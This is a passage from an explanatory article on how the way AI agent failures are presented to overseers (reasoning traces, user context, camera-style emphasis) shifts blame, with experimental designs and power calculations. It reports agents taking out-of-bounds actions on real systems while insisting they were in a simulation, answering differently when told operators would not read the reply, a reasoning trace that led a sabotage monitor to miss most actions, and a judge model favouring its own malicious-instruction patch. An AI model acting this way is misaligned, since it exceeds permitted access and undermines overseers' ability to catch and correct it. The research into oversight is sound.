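| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs that the internet was real, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation | Stronger signs hardly changed what it did |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that its target was real | It stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point |
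| Claude Opus 4.7 | Continued after recognising a real system, which it took to be part of the exercise | It mostly held back when a notice said access was not permitted |

The middle row shows how much a reviewer can misread a single record. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about newer models because this one had stopped. The re-runs continued for at most ten more actions, so the model might have stopped in more of them if they had run longer. Still, the original record may show the model behaving better than it usually does.

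Anthropic tested whether the evidence in the Mythos 5 incident had been unclear. It showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent that way. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but during the incident it kept attributing them to the simulation.

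Researchers then edited the record and ran the model again from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. When given stronger evidence that the system was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent. It still went ahead with out-of-bounds actions in about 45 per cent of runs, the same share as before, so its stated belief did not decide its behaviour. The model dropped its original plan only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

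Re-running the model is a version of Dekker's exercise that nobody can carry out on a human operator. Reviewers of the Tempe crash could ask what the driver would have done on a better-lit road, but they couldn't repeat the drive to find out. The method is limited because a re-run starts from a history in which the model has already chosen its course, and because other models graded most of the results.

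Interviewing the model was less reliable. Anthropic paused the record at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when told that the operators wouldn't read the reply. The wording of the questions also changed the answers. If a reviewer only asks an agent for its account, the answer may therefore depend as much on the question as on what happened.

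One Anthropic result comes close to an experiment on how the record shown to a reviewer changes its judgement. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 record to an automated monitor, a model judge that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when the record included the reasoning, because the reasoning led it to believe that the environment was simulated and the actions were permitted. It flagged about 50 per cent when only the reasoning was removed.

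The model's belief is relevant to blame, since someone who honestly thinks a target is fictional is less culpable than someone who knows it is real. A reviewer assigning fault could therefore have good reason to be somewhat more lenient after reading the trace. But the monitor accepted a false claim about the facts, which is neither an information effect nor a pure effect of emphasis. It also flagged actions rather than assigning shares of fault, and nobody has reported how people would react to the same two versions.

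Removing the trace isn't a general solution, either. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised flags only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. The commands and their results alone did not trigger the monitor.

The people running the tests also made errors. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. The instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 realised that it had broken its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it tried to give up seven more times. The fault explains much of the situation, but it does not excuse everything that followed, because the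 model also went on to enter another party's system.

The fuller record also linked part of the models' misbehaviour to a decision by their developer. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had worried that they made the model lazy, and its employees preferred the version without them. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, although it found no single root cause. Weighing the model's fault against the developer's can therefore be misleading, since the developer's actions may have caused the defect in the model.

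Readers of the same assessment can still emphasise different parts of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent model failures, because one outside firm had built all the tests. Anthropic calls a configuration error the proximate cause, but spends most of its assessment on the models' conduct. The two positions are compatible, because the error let the models reach real systems and the misalignment explains what they did there.

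The change between July and September doesn't prove a viewpoint effect. The same company did both reviews, but for the second it had more transcripts, new experiments and several more weeks, any of which could justify a different conclusion. Both times, it was also judging its own models and tests. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff.

### A chat record in court

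In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a San Francisco court. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing had ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

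In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the full chat history showed that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It argued that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. It also accused the family of quoting the chats selectively, and submitted fuller transcripts to the court under seal. The family's lawyer responded that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam himself.

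The count of flagged messages draws attention to the company as a party that had warnings and allegedly did nothing with them. The count of referrals makes the chatbot look as if it kept trying to help. Both counts could be accurate, but neither includes the order of events or what followed each message. If the chatbot recommended a helpline and then continued the same conversation, either side could cite the exchange.

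OpenAI's claim about his earlier suicidal thoughts matters both to what caused his death and to how much care the chatbot should have taken. If the thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, they suggest his death had other causes, which may reduce the chatbot's role in it. But if he told the chatbot about them, there was more reason for it to respond carefully. A reviewer would need to know which of these facts appeared in the chats and when, and what OpenAI's systems did with them at the time. Readers also know how the conversations ended, which makes early messages look more ominous than they may have when he sent them.

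The full transcripts would restore the order of the messages and show whether the chatbot's replies changed over the months. They would still leave out what happened outside the chat, such as conversations with family or doctors, so even a reviewer with the complete chat record would mostly see the user and the chatbot.

The dispute can't show how much the choice of excerpts affects blame. Each side chose both facts and emphasis to win, and neither measured how readers would divide the fault. Even a verdict wouldn't show the effect, because the same jury can't decide the case afresh after reading different excerpts.

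## Testing whether a view shifts blame

To find a viewpoint effect, a team has to show comparable overseers the same case with different emphases. A few dozen failures, some real and some staged, are enough to start with. The raters should be the same kind of people as the eventual overseers, or the same model if a model will be the overseer.

### Five views of each case

Every view starts from the same base record, which contains the user's instruction, the agent's commands, the permission settings and the harm. In a two-by-two design, four views add the reasoning trace, the user's circumstances, both or neither. A fifth view controls for length. The fault shares in this table are invented.

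| View | Reasoning trace | User's circumstances | Model's average fault share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Hidden | Hidden | 50% |
| Trace | Shown | Hidden | 60% |
| Circumstances | Hidden | Shown | 42% |
| Both | Shown | Shown | 46% |
| Control | Filler of equal length | Hidden | 56% |

Here, showing readers the trace adds ten points to the model's share of the blame when they don't know the user's circumstances, but only four when they do. A team that tested the trace alone would overestimate its effect on reviewers who see the whole file.

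A trace usually adds information and also emphasizes the agent, so the four main views can't show which of the two shifts blame. The control separates them by using filler that is as long as the trace but contains no relevant fact missing from the base record. In the thesis case, the filler could be 400 words recounting how the agent opened the folder, read the file names and ran each command, all of which the log already lists. Filler about an unrelated subject would match the trace's length but wouldn't make the agent prominent.

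In the table, the filler alone raises the model's share of the blame by six points, which is a viewpoint effect. The other four points come from the trace's contents and may or may not be justified. To test whether showing the user's circumstances also has a viewpoint effect, a team needs another control with filler about the user.

Researchers use a similar control to study why agents fail. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on the agent's history should rerun the agent from the same point with a different history. One option is a placebo history of the same length with harmless content.

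Each human rater should judge about ten cases, all in the same view, while other raters judge the same cases in the other views. Showing each rater a mix of views would take fewer people, but a rater who gets a trace for only some cases may work out what the team is testing.

### Cases with a planted cause

Because a change in blame doesn't show which view was better, the team needs to plant the cause of the failure in some cases. It can then score how accurate the blame is under each view, as well as whether it changes.

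The team starts from a successful run, such as one where the student writes "clean up the thesis folder but keep the interview transcripts" and the agent does so. It then makes three faulty versions. In the first, the team replaces a step so that the agent mistakes the transcripts for old drafts. In the second, it cuts the words about transcripts from the instruction. In the third, the operator's software drops those words when it shortens the conversation history. All three versions should end in the same loss, so that the overseer can't use the size of the harm to work out who was at fault.

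The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures made in roughly this way, by replaying the successful part of a run exactly and then injecting an error. The benchmark's makers kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark. A team should do the same, since an error that the agent later repaired didn't cause the failure.

Replaying a run exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved copies of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Replays from the same saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states at one failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one. This happened because the saved copies left out the position of the random number generator. The team should therefore also rerun the unaltered version and check that it still succeeds.

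Having an expert or a strong model read each record and mark the mistake may not be a reliable substitute for these tests. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked labels from four leading models by restarting coding agents from different points in their failed runs. For 66 per cent of the mistakes the models had marked, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step.

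The planted causes also need to be balanced between the parties. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker judge models tend to attribute an agent's failures to defects in the task, so they would look very accurate on a test in which the task was always defective. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar flaw in the first version of its own benchmark. The right answer always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" would have scored perfectly.

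With balanced cases, the team can also see whether a trace helps raters distinguish model errors from instruction errors. Suppose the trace raises the model's average share of the blame from 55 to 67 per cent when the planted error was the model's, and from 40 to 52 per cent when it was in the instruction. Both shares rise by 12 points, so raters distinguish the two no better than before. If the shares had instead moved from 55 to 70 and from 40 to 28, the trace would have helped. A shift in the same direction in both cases is a good reason to look closely at the control, but it doesn't prove a viewpoint effect, because the raters may have been too easy on the model to begin with.

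A few test cases should have records that don't show who is at fault. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built pairs of runs with faults in different places, then hid enough of each record to make the two look identical. The right response is that the record doesn't contain enough information to identify the culprit, but two of the five models they tested named one every time. These pairs are useful for testing emphasis because adding the same filler to both records can't help raters tell them apart. If the filler changes whom raters name, the reason can't be that it helped them find the culprit.

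### What to ask the raters

Raters should answer four questions about each case.

- How much of the fault belongs to the model, the user and the operator (whoever set up the agent and its permissions)? The shares must add up to 100 per cent.
- Which of the three was the main cause of the loss? This is a forced choice, except in the unanswerable cases and some ordinary ones mixed in with them, where raters can also answer "cannot tell".
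- How confident are you in that choice, from 0 to 100?
- How good was the agent's response, from 1 to 7, whoever was at fault?

Only the forced choice can be scored against the planted cause. Fault shares have no correct answer in the same sense, because a rater can accept that an error planted in the instruction made the difference between success and failure and still think the agent should have asked about it.

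All views must offer the same list of parties, because taking one party off the list moves its blame to the others, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they removed the AI system. The other shares don't always grow in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers, the user or the victim gained more than a proportional share of the blame. A team that listed the operator only in some views could therefore mistake the effect of the list for an effect of the view.

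If the model's share of the blame rises by ten points, raters may be blaming the model more or the user less. Asking some raters to score each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, as Carro and Lagnado did, would show which.

People's confidence in their verdicts is worth recording, although in a simulated trial by Lassiter and colleagues, the camera's viewpoint changed the verdicts without reliably changing that confidence.

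Quality ratings can stay the same while blame changes, so a team that collects only those ratings could miss the effect of a view. Suppose raters who see the trace and raters who see the student's circumstances both give the deletion 2 out of 7, but the first group puts 70 per cent of the fault on the model and the second puts 40 per cent. Learning that the student had no backup could even lower the quality rating while leading raters to put more of the fault on her.

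### How many human judgments

The usual standard is 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance. A test that meets it will detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five, and will report an effect that doesn't exist one time in twenty. For a forced choice, the number of judgments needed in each view is about

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where δ is the difference between the two proportions and p is their average. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and the two numbers in the brackets come from the significance level and the power.

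The camera studies give a rough idea of the effect size to plan for. In the simulated trial by Lassiter and colleagues, 31 per cent of mock jurors convicted after seeing one camera view and 15 per cent after seeing the other. The average of these rates is 0.23 and the difference is 0.16, so n is about 111.

For ratings and fault shares, n ≈ 16/d², where d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of answers. In the first experiment by Turner and colleagues, the camera's effect on judgments of intent was d = 0.43, which gives an n of about 87. An effect of d = 0.5 gives an n of 64, which matches a power analysis that Carro and Lagnado report.

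These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person. A rater who is hard on the model in one case will probably be hard on it in the next, so ten judgments from one rater are worth less than ten from separate people. If each rater judges m cases and the correlation between one rater's answers is ρ, the numbers have to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten cases per rater and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The forced choice needs about 311 judgments per view, or 32 raters, and the fault shares need about 244, or 25 raters. Five views with 32 raters each would take 160 people and produce 1,600 judgments. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and the team should replace it with an estimate from a pilot. If the correlation is 0.4, the multiplier is 4.6.

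These numbers are enough to compare two views, such as the control and the base. Testing whether the trace's effect depends on the user's circumstances combines the noise from four views, so detecting a difference of the same size takes twice as many judgments per view.

The effect of viewpoint alone may well be smaller than the effects in the camera studies, where the angle often also changed which facts viewers could see. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, blame ratings had a standard deviation of 24 points for the AI and 35 for the user. If fault shares have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a five-point shift takes 576 independent judgments per view, or about 1,613 if each rater makes ten, which few teams will pay for. A team that finds no effect with 32 raters per view should report the smallest effect it could have detected, because a five-point shift might still matter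 when every preference comparison uses the same view.

The formulas also treat the cases as fixed. Hundreds of judgments about the same ten deletions could show very precisely how people judge those ten and still be a poor guide to how they judge other failures. Adding cases, rather than raters, helps with this.

### Model judges: counting reversals

A model judge can see the same case in every view without remembering the others if each judgment starts in a new conversation. It therefore makes sense to compare the judge's verdicts on the same case. The team counts the cases where the judge blamed the model only in the first view and the cases where it blamed the model only in the second. The team leaves out cases with the same verdict in both views.

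If the view made no difference, the direction of each reversal would be like a coin toss. With n reversals, of which k go in the less common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When Li and colleagues changed the judge's role in failures involving a person and an agent, GPT-5's verdicts reversed 22 times in one direction and once in the other. That gives 2 × (1 + 23)/2²³, or about 0.000006. GPT-5.1's split of 5 to 1 gives 2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶, or 0.22, which is not distinguishable from chance.

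The second result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is immune. Six reversals can reach the 5 per cent level only if they all go the same way. Detecting a true split of four to one with 80 per cent power takes about 20 reversals. Getting that many would take about 87 cases at GPT-5's reversal rate of 23 per cent, and about 333 at GPT-5.1's rate of 6 per cent.

The team also has to run the judge several times on each view, because its verdict can change even when the input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical comparisons at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's answers repeatable. Between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. The team can take the majority verdict for each case and view, then count reversals between views. It shouldn't count five runs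 of 100 cases as 500 cases, because that would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract this noise by giving each item to a judge four times, twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. The same method works for views. If a judge agrees with itself 96 per cent of the time when the view stays the same and 88 per cent when it changes, the view accounts for about eight points of disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when a judge agrees with itself less than 90 per cent of the time under the same wording, because a very erratic judge already disagrees with itself so often that it can look insensitive to the change.

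A judge can give consistent answers and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time on one set of comparisons, but changed 36.7 per cent of them when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as consistent, but changed only 2 per cent after the swap. The team should therefore vary the order of the parties in the questions, and the order of the trace and the circumstances in the view that shows both. It should also test the judge it plans to use, since judges differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86 per cent of the time but with one another only 76 per cent.

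### How the test can mislead

Unequal length is the easiest problem to miss, because traces vary so much. If the control shifts blame about as far as the trace does, or if the shift grows with trace length across cases, length or repetition is probably the cause. Fixing the length can create a worse problem, as when Bellibatlu and colleagues balanced the lengths of their items and accidentally made some of them harder. A few comprehension questions would reveal a difference in difficulty, since readers of the control should get as many right as readers of the trace.

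One view can also reveal more about the outcome than another. The student's circumstances might include a message she wrote after the deletion, saying that those were her only copies, while readers of the trace learn only that some drafts are gone. The team should ask everyone at the end what was lost. Different answers between views would show that the views gave different facts. Extra information distorts the comparison even if it makes judges more accurate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that one automated method named the responsible component in 59.1 per cent of failed runs, and in 65.9 per cent when it also had the correct answer to the original task. A team that supplied that answer only with the trace might credit the improvement to the trace itself.

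Raters who guess the study's purpose may correct for the viewpoint's effect, or give the researchers the answers they seem to want. Raters usually guess the purpose only after several cases, so the shift in blame will differ between the first case and the last, or between raters who can name the purpose afterwards and those who can't. Asking raters why they blamed someone is less useful than making these comparisons. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a few jurors learned how their fault shares affected compensation, then changed the shares just enough to change who would be paid. Those who explained the change mostly cited a new argument or assumption about the facts, and none mentioned the money.

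When a case has only one plausible culprit, changing the view cannot shift the blame. Fault shares then bunch near 0 or 100 per cent in every view, and model judges produce hardly any reversals. This may be why GPT-5.1 produced few. Researchers can remove such cases by running a pilot with the base record, perhaps keeping only those where the model's average share is between 25 and 75 per cent. Intuition is less reliable than a pilot. For example, Nguyen and colleagues wrote two of their scenarios so that the victim would bear about half of the fault, but jurors assigned the victim an average of 64 per cent in one and 41 per cent in the other.

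Finally, an average can hide opposite shifts. If a trace makes half of the raters blame the model more and the other half blame it less, the average fault share may not move, but the individual shares will spread out. In the paired test, opposite shifts appear as a large number of reversals split about evenly between the two directions. If a model judge reverses 15 times in each direction when the view changes, but only six times in total when the same view is repeated, the coin-toss test would show no overall shift even though the view is changing many verdicts. The team should then look at the cases where the planted cause was the model separately from those where it was the user, because a trace that correctly raised the model's blame in the first group and lowered it in the second would produce the same even split.

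## Choosing what to show and correcting the view

A team that finds a viewpoint effect can warn its overseers, change what they see or, if the overseer is a model, train it to resist the effect. Most tests of these remedies asked people to watch filmed confessions and judge whether a suspect was guilty or had confessed freely. A team therefore mostly has to infer how well the remedies would work when an overseer divides blame between a model and its user.

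### Warnings and careful thought

The easiest remedy is to tell people about the bias. Lassiter and colleagues tried this in a simulated trial of Bradley Page, which they filmed in a real courtroom with a retired judge presiding. The 205 mock jurors, 73 adults from Ohio communities and 132 students, watched two and a half hours of testimony and argument as well as the half-hour confession, and gave their verdicts without discussion. When the camera focused on the suspect, 31 per cent found him guilty, compared with 15 per cent when the focus was equal.

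The judge asked some jurors to consider whether the confession was reliable and fairly obtained. Others heard the same request and a warning not to let the camera's perspective influence them. The judge gave these instructions either just before the confession or at the end of the trial.

| Judge's instruction | Guilty, equal focus | Guilty, camera on suspect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% of 18 | 38% of 24 | 27 points |
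| Reliability and fairness, before | 29% of 14 | 40% of 20 | 11 points |
| Reliability and fairness, after | 16% of 32 | 30% of 20 | 14 points |
| The same plus a camera warning, before | 20% of 20 | 25% of 20 | 5 points |
| The same plus a camera warning, after | 0% of 15 | 23% of 22 | 23 points |

The instructions had no significant effect on the verdicts or on the size of the camera bias, and Lassiter and colleagues concluded that the bias is hard to override. But the groups were too small for a firm conclusion about warnings. The gap after an early warning was five points, or one juror in 20. That is about 22 points smaller than the gap without instructions, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −14 to 57 points. The trial therefore can't show whether an early warning removes most of the bias or has no effect. Detecting a 22-point reduction reliably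 would take about 110 jurors in each of the four groups.

Hopes for the early warning should also be modest. The gap narrowed partly because more of the warned jurors convicted under equal focus (20 per cent against 11), which a good correction shouldn't cause.

A plainer warning did not detectably reduce the effect of camera angle in an experiment with 104 students, reported in *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002). Before showing a short burglary confession, the experimenter told half of the students that the camera angle could affect their judgments and that they should concentrate on what the suspect and detective said and did. On a voluntariness index from 3 to 27, students rated the confession 19.54 when the camera focused on the suspect and 16.71 when it focused on the detective. In another experiment, half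 of 87 students pressed a button whenever either man said or did something important, but this did not remove the bias either.

More explicit instructions have worked better. Elek, Ware and Ratcliff (2012), in *Knowing when the camera lies*, showed 156 mock jurors recordings of authentic confessions, some true and some false. Jurors told to correct for the camera judged the confessor less harshly after a suspect-focus recording, but only when the confession was false. The instructions were based on a theory that people can correct for a bias only if they know its direction and rough size, and the experimenter's warning to the 104 students included neither.

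Nobody yet knows whether a reasoning trace's emphasis raises or lowers the model's share of the blame, so a team that wants to warn overseers about traces would first have to measure the effect on its own cases. If it guessed the direction instead and was wrong, a persuasive warning could make the verdicts worse.

Making people answerable for their verdicts doesn't seem to reduce the effect of camera focus. Lassiter and colleagues told about half of 63 students that they would have to explain their decision to a local judge, and had those students write down the details of their appointments. These students cited more parts of the confession than the others (4.33 against 2.77) and connected them in more complex ways. But 73 per cent of them still called the confession voluntary when the camera was on the suspect, compared with 41 per cent under equal focus. The figures were similar among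 students who expected no meeting, at 76 and 43 per cent.

With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but there is no sign of one in the gaps of 32 and 33 points. The result also fits the attention account of the camera bias. If the camera affects what people notice, thinking harder won't recover what they missed. Asking raters to justify each choice in writing, as Nvidia did for its preference dataset, may improve their work in other ways but probably won't remove a viewpoint effect.

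### Giving both parties the same prominence

Changing the view has better evidence behind it than warning people about it. In the simulated trial, the conviction rate with equal focus was about half the rate with the camera on the suspect.

Lassiter and colleagues also tested a more drastic change, pointing the camera at the interrogator. Forty-two adults deliberated in groups for up to 45 minutes and then gave individual verdicts. Eight of the 20 who saw the equal-focus tape (40 per cent) found Page guilty, compared with one of the 22 who saw the interrogator-focus tape (5 per cent). The 35-point difference is large but probably less certain than it looks, because the significance test treated the verdicts as independent even though people had discussed the case together.

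Fewer convictions mean better judgment only if the confession was false. Many experts doubt Page's confession, but no evidence proves he was innocent. Lassiter and colleagues therefore mention another simulation, unpublished at the time, about Peter Reilly, who confessed to killing his mother and was wrongly convicted. Viewers of the interrogator-focus tape were again the least likely to think the suspect guilty, and because Reilly was innocent, their judgments were the most accurate. But a view that makes everyone look less guilty will always do well on innocent suspects. If it cuts conviction rates by 35 percentage points for guilty and innocent people alike, and half of the suspects are guilty, it prevents as many correct convictions as wrongful ones.

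The instructions that Elek and colleagues tested did better by this standard, because they made jurors more lenient when a confession was false but not when it was true. A team choosing how to show AI failures to overseers should look for the same pattern. If showing the student's deadline lowers her share of the blame for the lost transcripts, the team can't tell whether this is an improvement until it tries the same view on cases where the user was at fault.

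When New Zealand's police introduced video recording of interviews nationally in the early 1990s, before most of this research existed, they chose equal focus and decided to film the officer and the suspect in profile. One of the project's authors wrote to the researchers in 1993 that the choice followed from their earlier work on camera angle, which then amounted to little more than the small shoplifting experiment. The decision was still sensible, because turning the camera costs almost nothing and the tape still records every word of the interview. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a recent review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), still recommends a neutral, equal-focus angle.

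But equal space on the screen doesn't guarantee equal attention. *The hidden consequences of racial salience in videotaped interrogations and confessions* (Lassiter, Jager and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which equal focus failed when the suspect belonged to a minority and the interrogator was white. According to *Videotaping interrogations could have foreseeable complications*, a summary of the work, white students watched confessions to a hit-and-run. They rated confessions by Chinese American and African American suspects as more voluntary than those by white suspects, and rated those minority suspects as more likely to be guilty.

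Stereotypes about crime don't easily explain this, because the students thought white people were more likely than Chinese Americans to commit a hit-and-run. The results also held after the researchers controlled for the students' prejudice. In the third experiment, the suspect was always Chinese American, and students paid more attention to what he said and did when the interrogator was white than when the interrogator was also Chinese American. Pickel, Warner and colleagues found in *Conceptualizing Defendants as Minorities Leads Mock Jurors to Make Biased Evaluations* that equal focus can also fail when jurors merely think of the defendant as a member of a minority.

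The side view shows neither face properly. A split screen from two cameras, with one full face on each half, would avoid this problem. But it equalises only the screen space each face gets, so a viewer could still spend most of the time watching one half.

Something similar could happen with written records, since a reviewer may find a page of an agent's private deliberations more interesting than a page of a student's messages. A team can reduce the risk by removing details that make someone stand out but have no bearing on fault, such as the user's ethnicity. The summary of the hit-and-run experiments also suggests giving people a transcript alongside the video. A rough equivalent for an AI failure is a plain log that describes each party's actions in the same neutral style.

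### Training a judge to keep its verdict

Asking a model to be fair seems to achieve little. Khullar and colleagues tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" in their neutral prompts, and the ratings hardly changed. Li and colleagues argue that a model in the agent's role tends to answer a request for objectivity with more defensive justifications, and they trained a judge instead.

The ReTAS (Reasoning via Thesis-Antithesis-Synthesis) method starts from failures with a known cause. These are wrong answers to questions about financial reports, like those QwQ-32B judged, and similar wrong answers about databases.

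GPT-5.1 then writes two lines of reasoning about each case, one as a defensive agent and one as a critical reviewer. Each starts with the reaction its role invites, checks this against the evidence and ends with a verdict. Both have to reach the same verdict. A small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to imitate these examples. In a second stage, it writes eight answers to each case, and training favours those with a higher reward:

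R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃.

R₁ rewards following the three-step format, R₂ rewards identifying the right cause, and R₃ rewards answering the original question correctly. The judge becomes more consistent because training rewards both roles for identifying the same known cause, although the formula doesn't compare their verdicts. Without R₂, the share of finance cases in which the judge excused the model only when playing the agent rose from 5.4 to 16.8 per cent.

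The table compares ReTAS with the prompted judge that reversed least often on each test.

| Test and judge | Found the right cause | Verdict changed with role | Excused the model only as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, ReTAS | 71.2% | 12.4% | 5.4% |
| Finance, QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Database, ReTAS | 61.4% | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| Database, Qwen3-30B | 55.6% | 25.0% | 10.4% |

This is an improvement for a much smaller model, but more than a fifth of the verdicts on the database test still changed with the judge's role. Unlike the prompted judges, ReTAS was also trained on the same kind of failure as each test. Training seems to have reduced the tendency to excuse the agent more than it reduced overall instability. On the finance test, about four fifths of QwQ-32B's reversals went in the agent's favour when the judge played the agent, compared with less than half for ReTAS.

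A developer who can't train a judge can still prompt one to reason in the three steps. Prompting the untrained Qwen3-4B this way lowered the share of cases it excused only when judging as the agent from 22.7 to 14.1 per cent on the finance test and from 22.2 to 15.6 per cent on the database test. It also made the answer for each judgment longer.

ReTAS corrects for the judge's role, but nobody has shown that it corrects for emphasis. A similar method might do so if a team trained the judge on pairs of views that contained the same facts but gave different parties more space. The facts would have to match exactly, because if only one view included a relevant warning, training the judge to give the same verdict on both would teach it to ignore evidence. The method also needs a known cause, and a share of fault has no correct value to train on.

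### When hiding a record does more harm

Hiding the reasoning trace or the user's circumstances removes undue emphasis on them, but it also removes the facts they contain. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the danger of leaving facts out. Experienced officers interrogated innocent people about a mock crime and wrote reports, which often omitted the tactics they had used. People who read only a report thought the interrogation was less coercive than people who read the transcript did, and were more likely to wrongly judge the suspect guilty.

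The simulated trials of Page also suggest how much a few missing facts can matter. Some jurors in the first trial wondered why there was no DNA evidence. For the second, Lassiter and colleagues told jurors that the killing took place in the mid-1980s, before such evidence was common. They also explained that a judge had already admitted the confession, and defined manslaughter more fully. The conviction rate under equal focus rose from 15 per cent in the first trial to 40 per cent in the second. The second trial also used different jurors, who deliberated, so the added facts may not explain all of this 25-point rise, but the rise is larger than the 16-point effect of the camera.

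Whether to hide a record depends on whether showing it or hiding it causes the larger error. In the earlier calculation about the thesis case, a line in the trace about the ambiguous instruction justified lowering the model's share of the fault from 50 to 35 per cent. Suppose the trace's emphasis also leads reviewers to add six points to the model's share. A reviewer who reads the trace arrives at 41 per cent, which is six points too high, but a reviewer who doesn't see it stays at 50 per cent, which is 15 points too high, so hiding the trace does more harm. If the trace only restated the task, no change from 50 per cent would be justified, and hiding it would prevent a six-point error.

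Hiding a record is worse than showing it when its facts justify a larger change in blame than its viewpoint causes. A team can estimate the viewpoint effect with the filler control, then use cases with a planted cause to test whether overseers identify the cause more accurately with or without the record.

In preference ratings, raters should always see the results of an agent's actions, even if the team leaves out the agent's reasoning. Otherwise training can reward the agent for hiding its errors.

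Hiding facts from someone is safer when they don't need them for their task. Kassin and colleagues recommend keeping confessions from forensic examiners so that a confession doesn't influence how they read other evidence. Similarly, an engineer checking whether the software notified the agent that the approval prompts were off doesn't need to read the agent's excuses, but whoever assigns fault at the end does need to read them.

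### A guide for ratings, debates and reviews

Five changes to the view seem worth considering. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only an inference.

| Change | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show both records | Tests on filmed confessions; inference for AI failures | More to read, and attention may still be unequal |
| Collect a verdict before revealing the reasoning | Inference | Two judgments per case, and people may cling to the first |
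| Swap the order | Tests that expose order effects in model judges; inference for blame | Twice as many model runs, or fewer people per order |
| Use a fresh context for a model judge | Tests on ratings of correctness and risk; inference for blame | The judge has to process the record again |
| Split views between reviewers | Inference | More reviewers, each of whom starts without some facts |

**Preference ratings.** Raters comparing two responses should see the reasoning behind both or neither. They should also see any of the user's circumstances that the model could have known about. If the reasoning matters, as it often does with agents, raters can first choose based on the responses and their results, then read both reasoning traces and choose again. The team should record both choices and what each rater saw.

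*Law and (rec)order* explains that a minority of police forces follow a similar order with body cameras. They make officers give a statement before watching the footage, because an officer who has watched it may report details from it rather than from memory. A rater has no memory of the event to protect, so the comparison supports only keeping a first answer given before the rater sees the trace, but doesn't show that this answer is better. Cases with a planted cause can show whether to use the first or the later answer for training.

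At 240 words a minute, reading two 400-word traces adds over three minutes to each comparison, or about 56 hours per thousand comparisons. It would be reasonable to include the traces in a random tenth of the comparisons first, and extend this only if they change many choices.

In a debate, both debaters should have access to the trace and the user's messages, and the judge should be able to check what they quote. If the debaters write simultaneously, half of the human judges can read one side first and half the other. A model judge can read both orders in separate conversations, and a person can decide the cases where its verdict reverses. If the debaters take turns, the team has to rerun the whole debate with the speaking order swapped, which roughly doubles the cost. Splitting the records between judges is a poor choice here because each judge would be unable to check some claims.

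A model judge should always work in a fresh context. In one test by Khullar and colleagues, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code when the patch was presented as its own work. Copying the record into a new conversation is easy, but the developer loses the savings from reusing earlier computation. The developer also needs to test the judge on actions it took itself, since a judge that is lenient toward its own work can seem reliable when it judges another model's.

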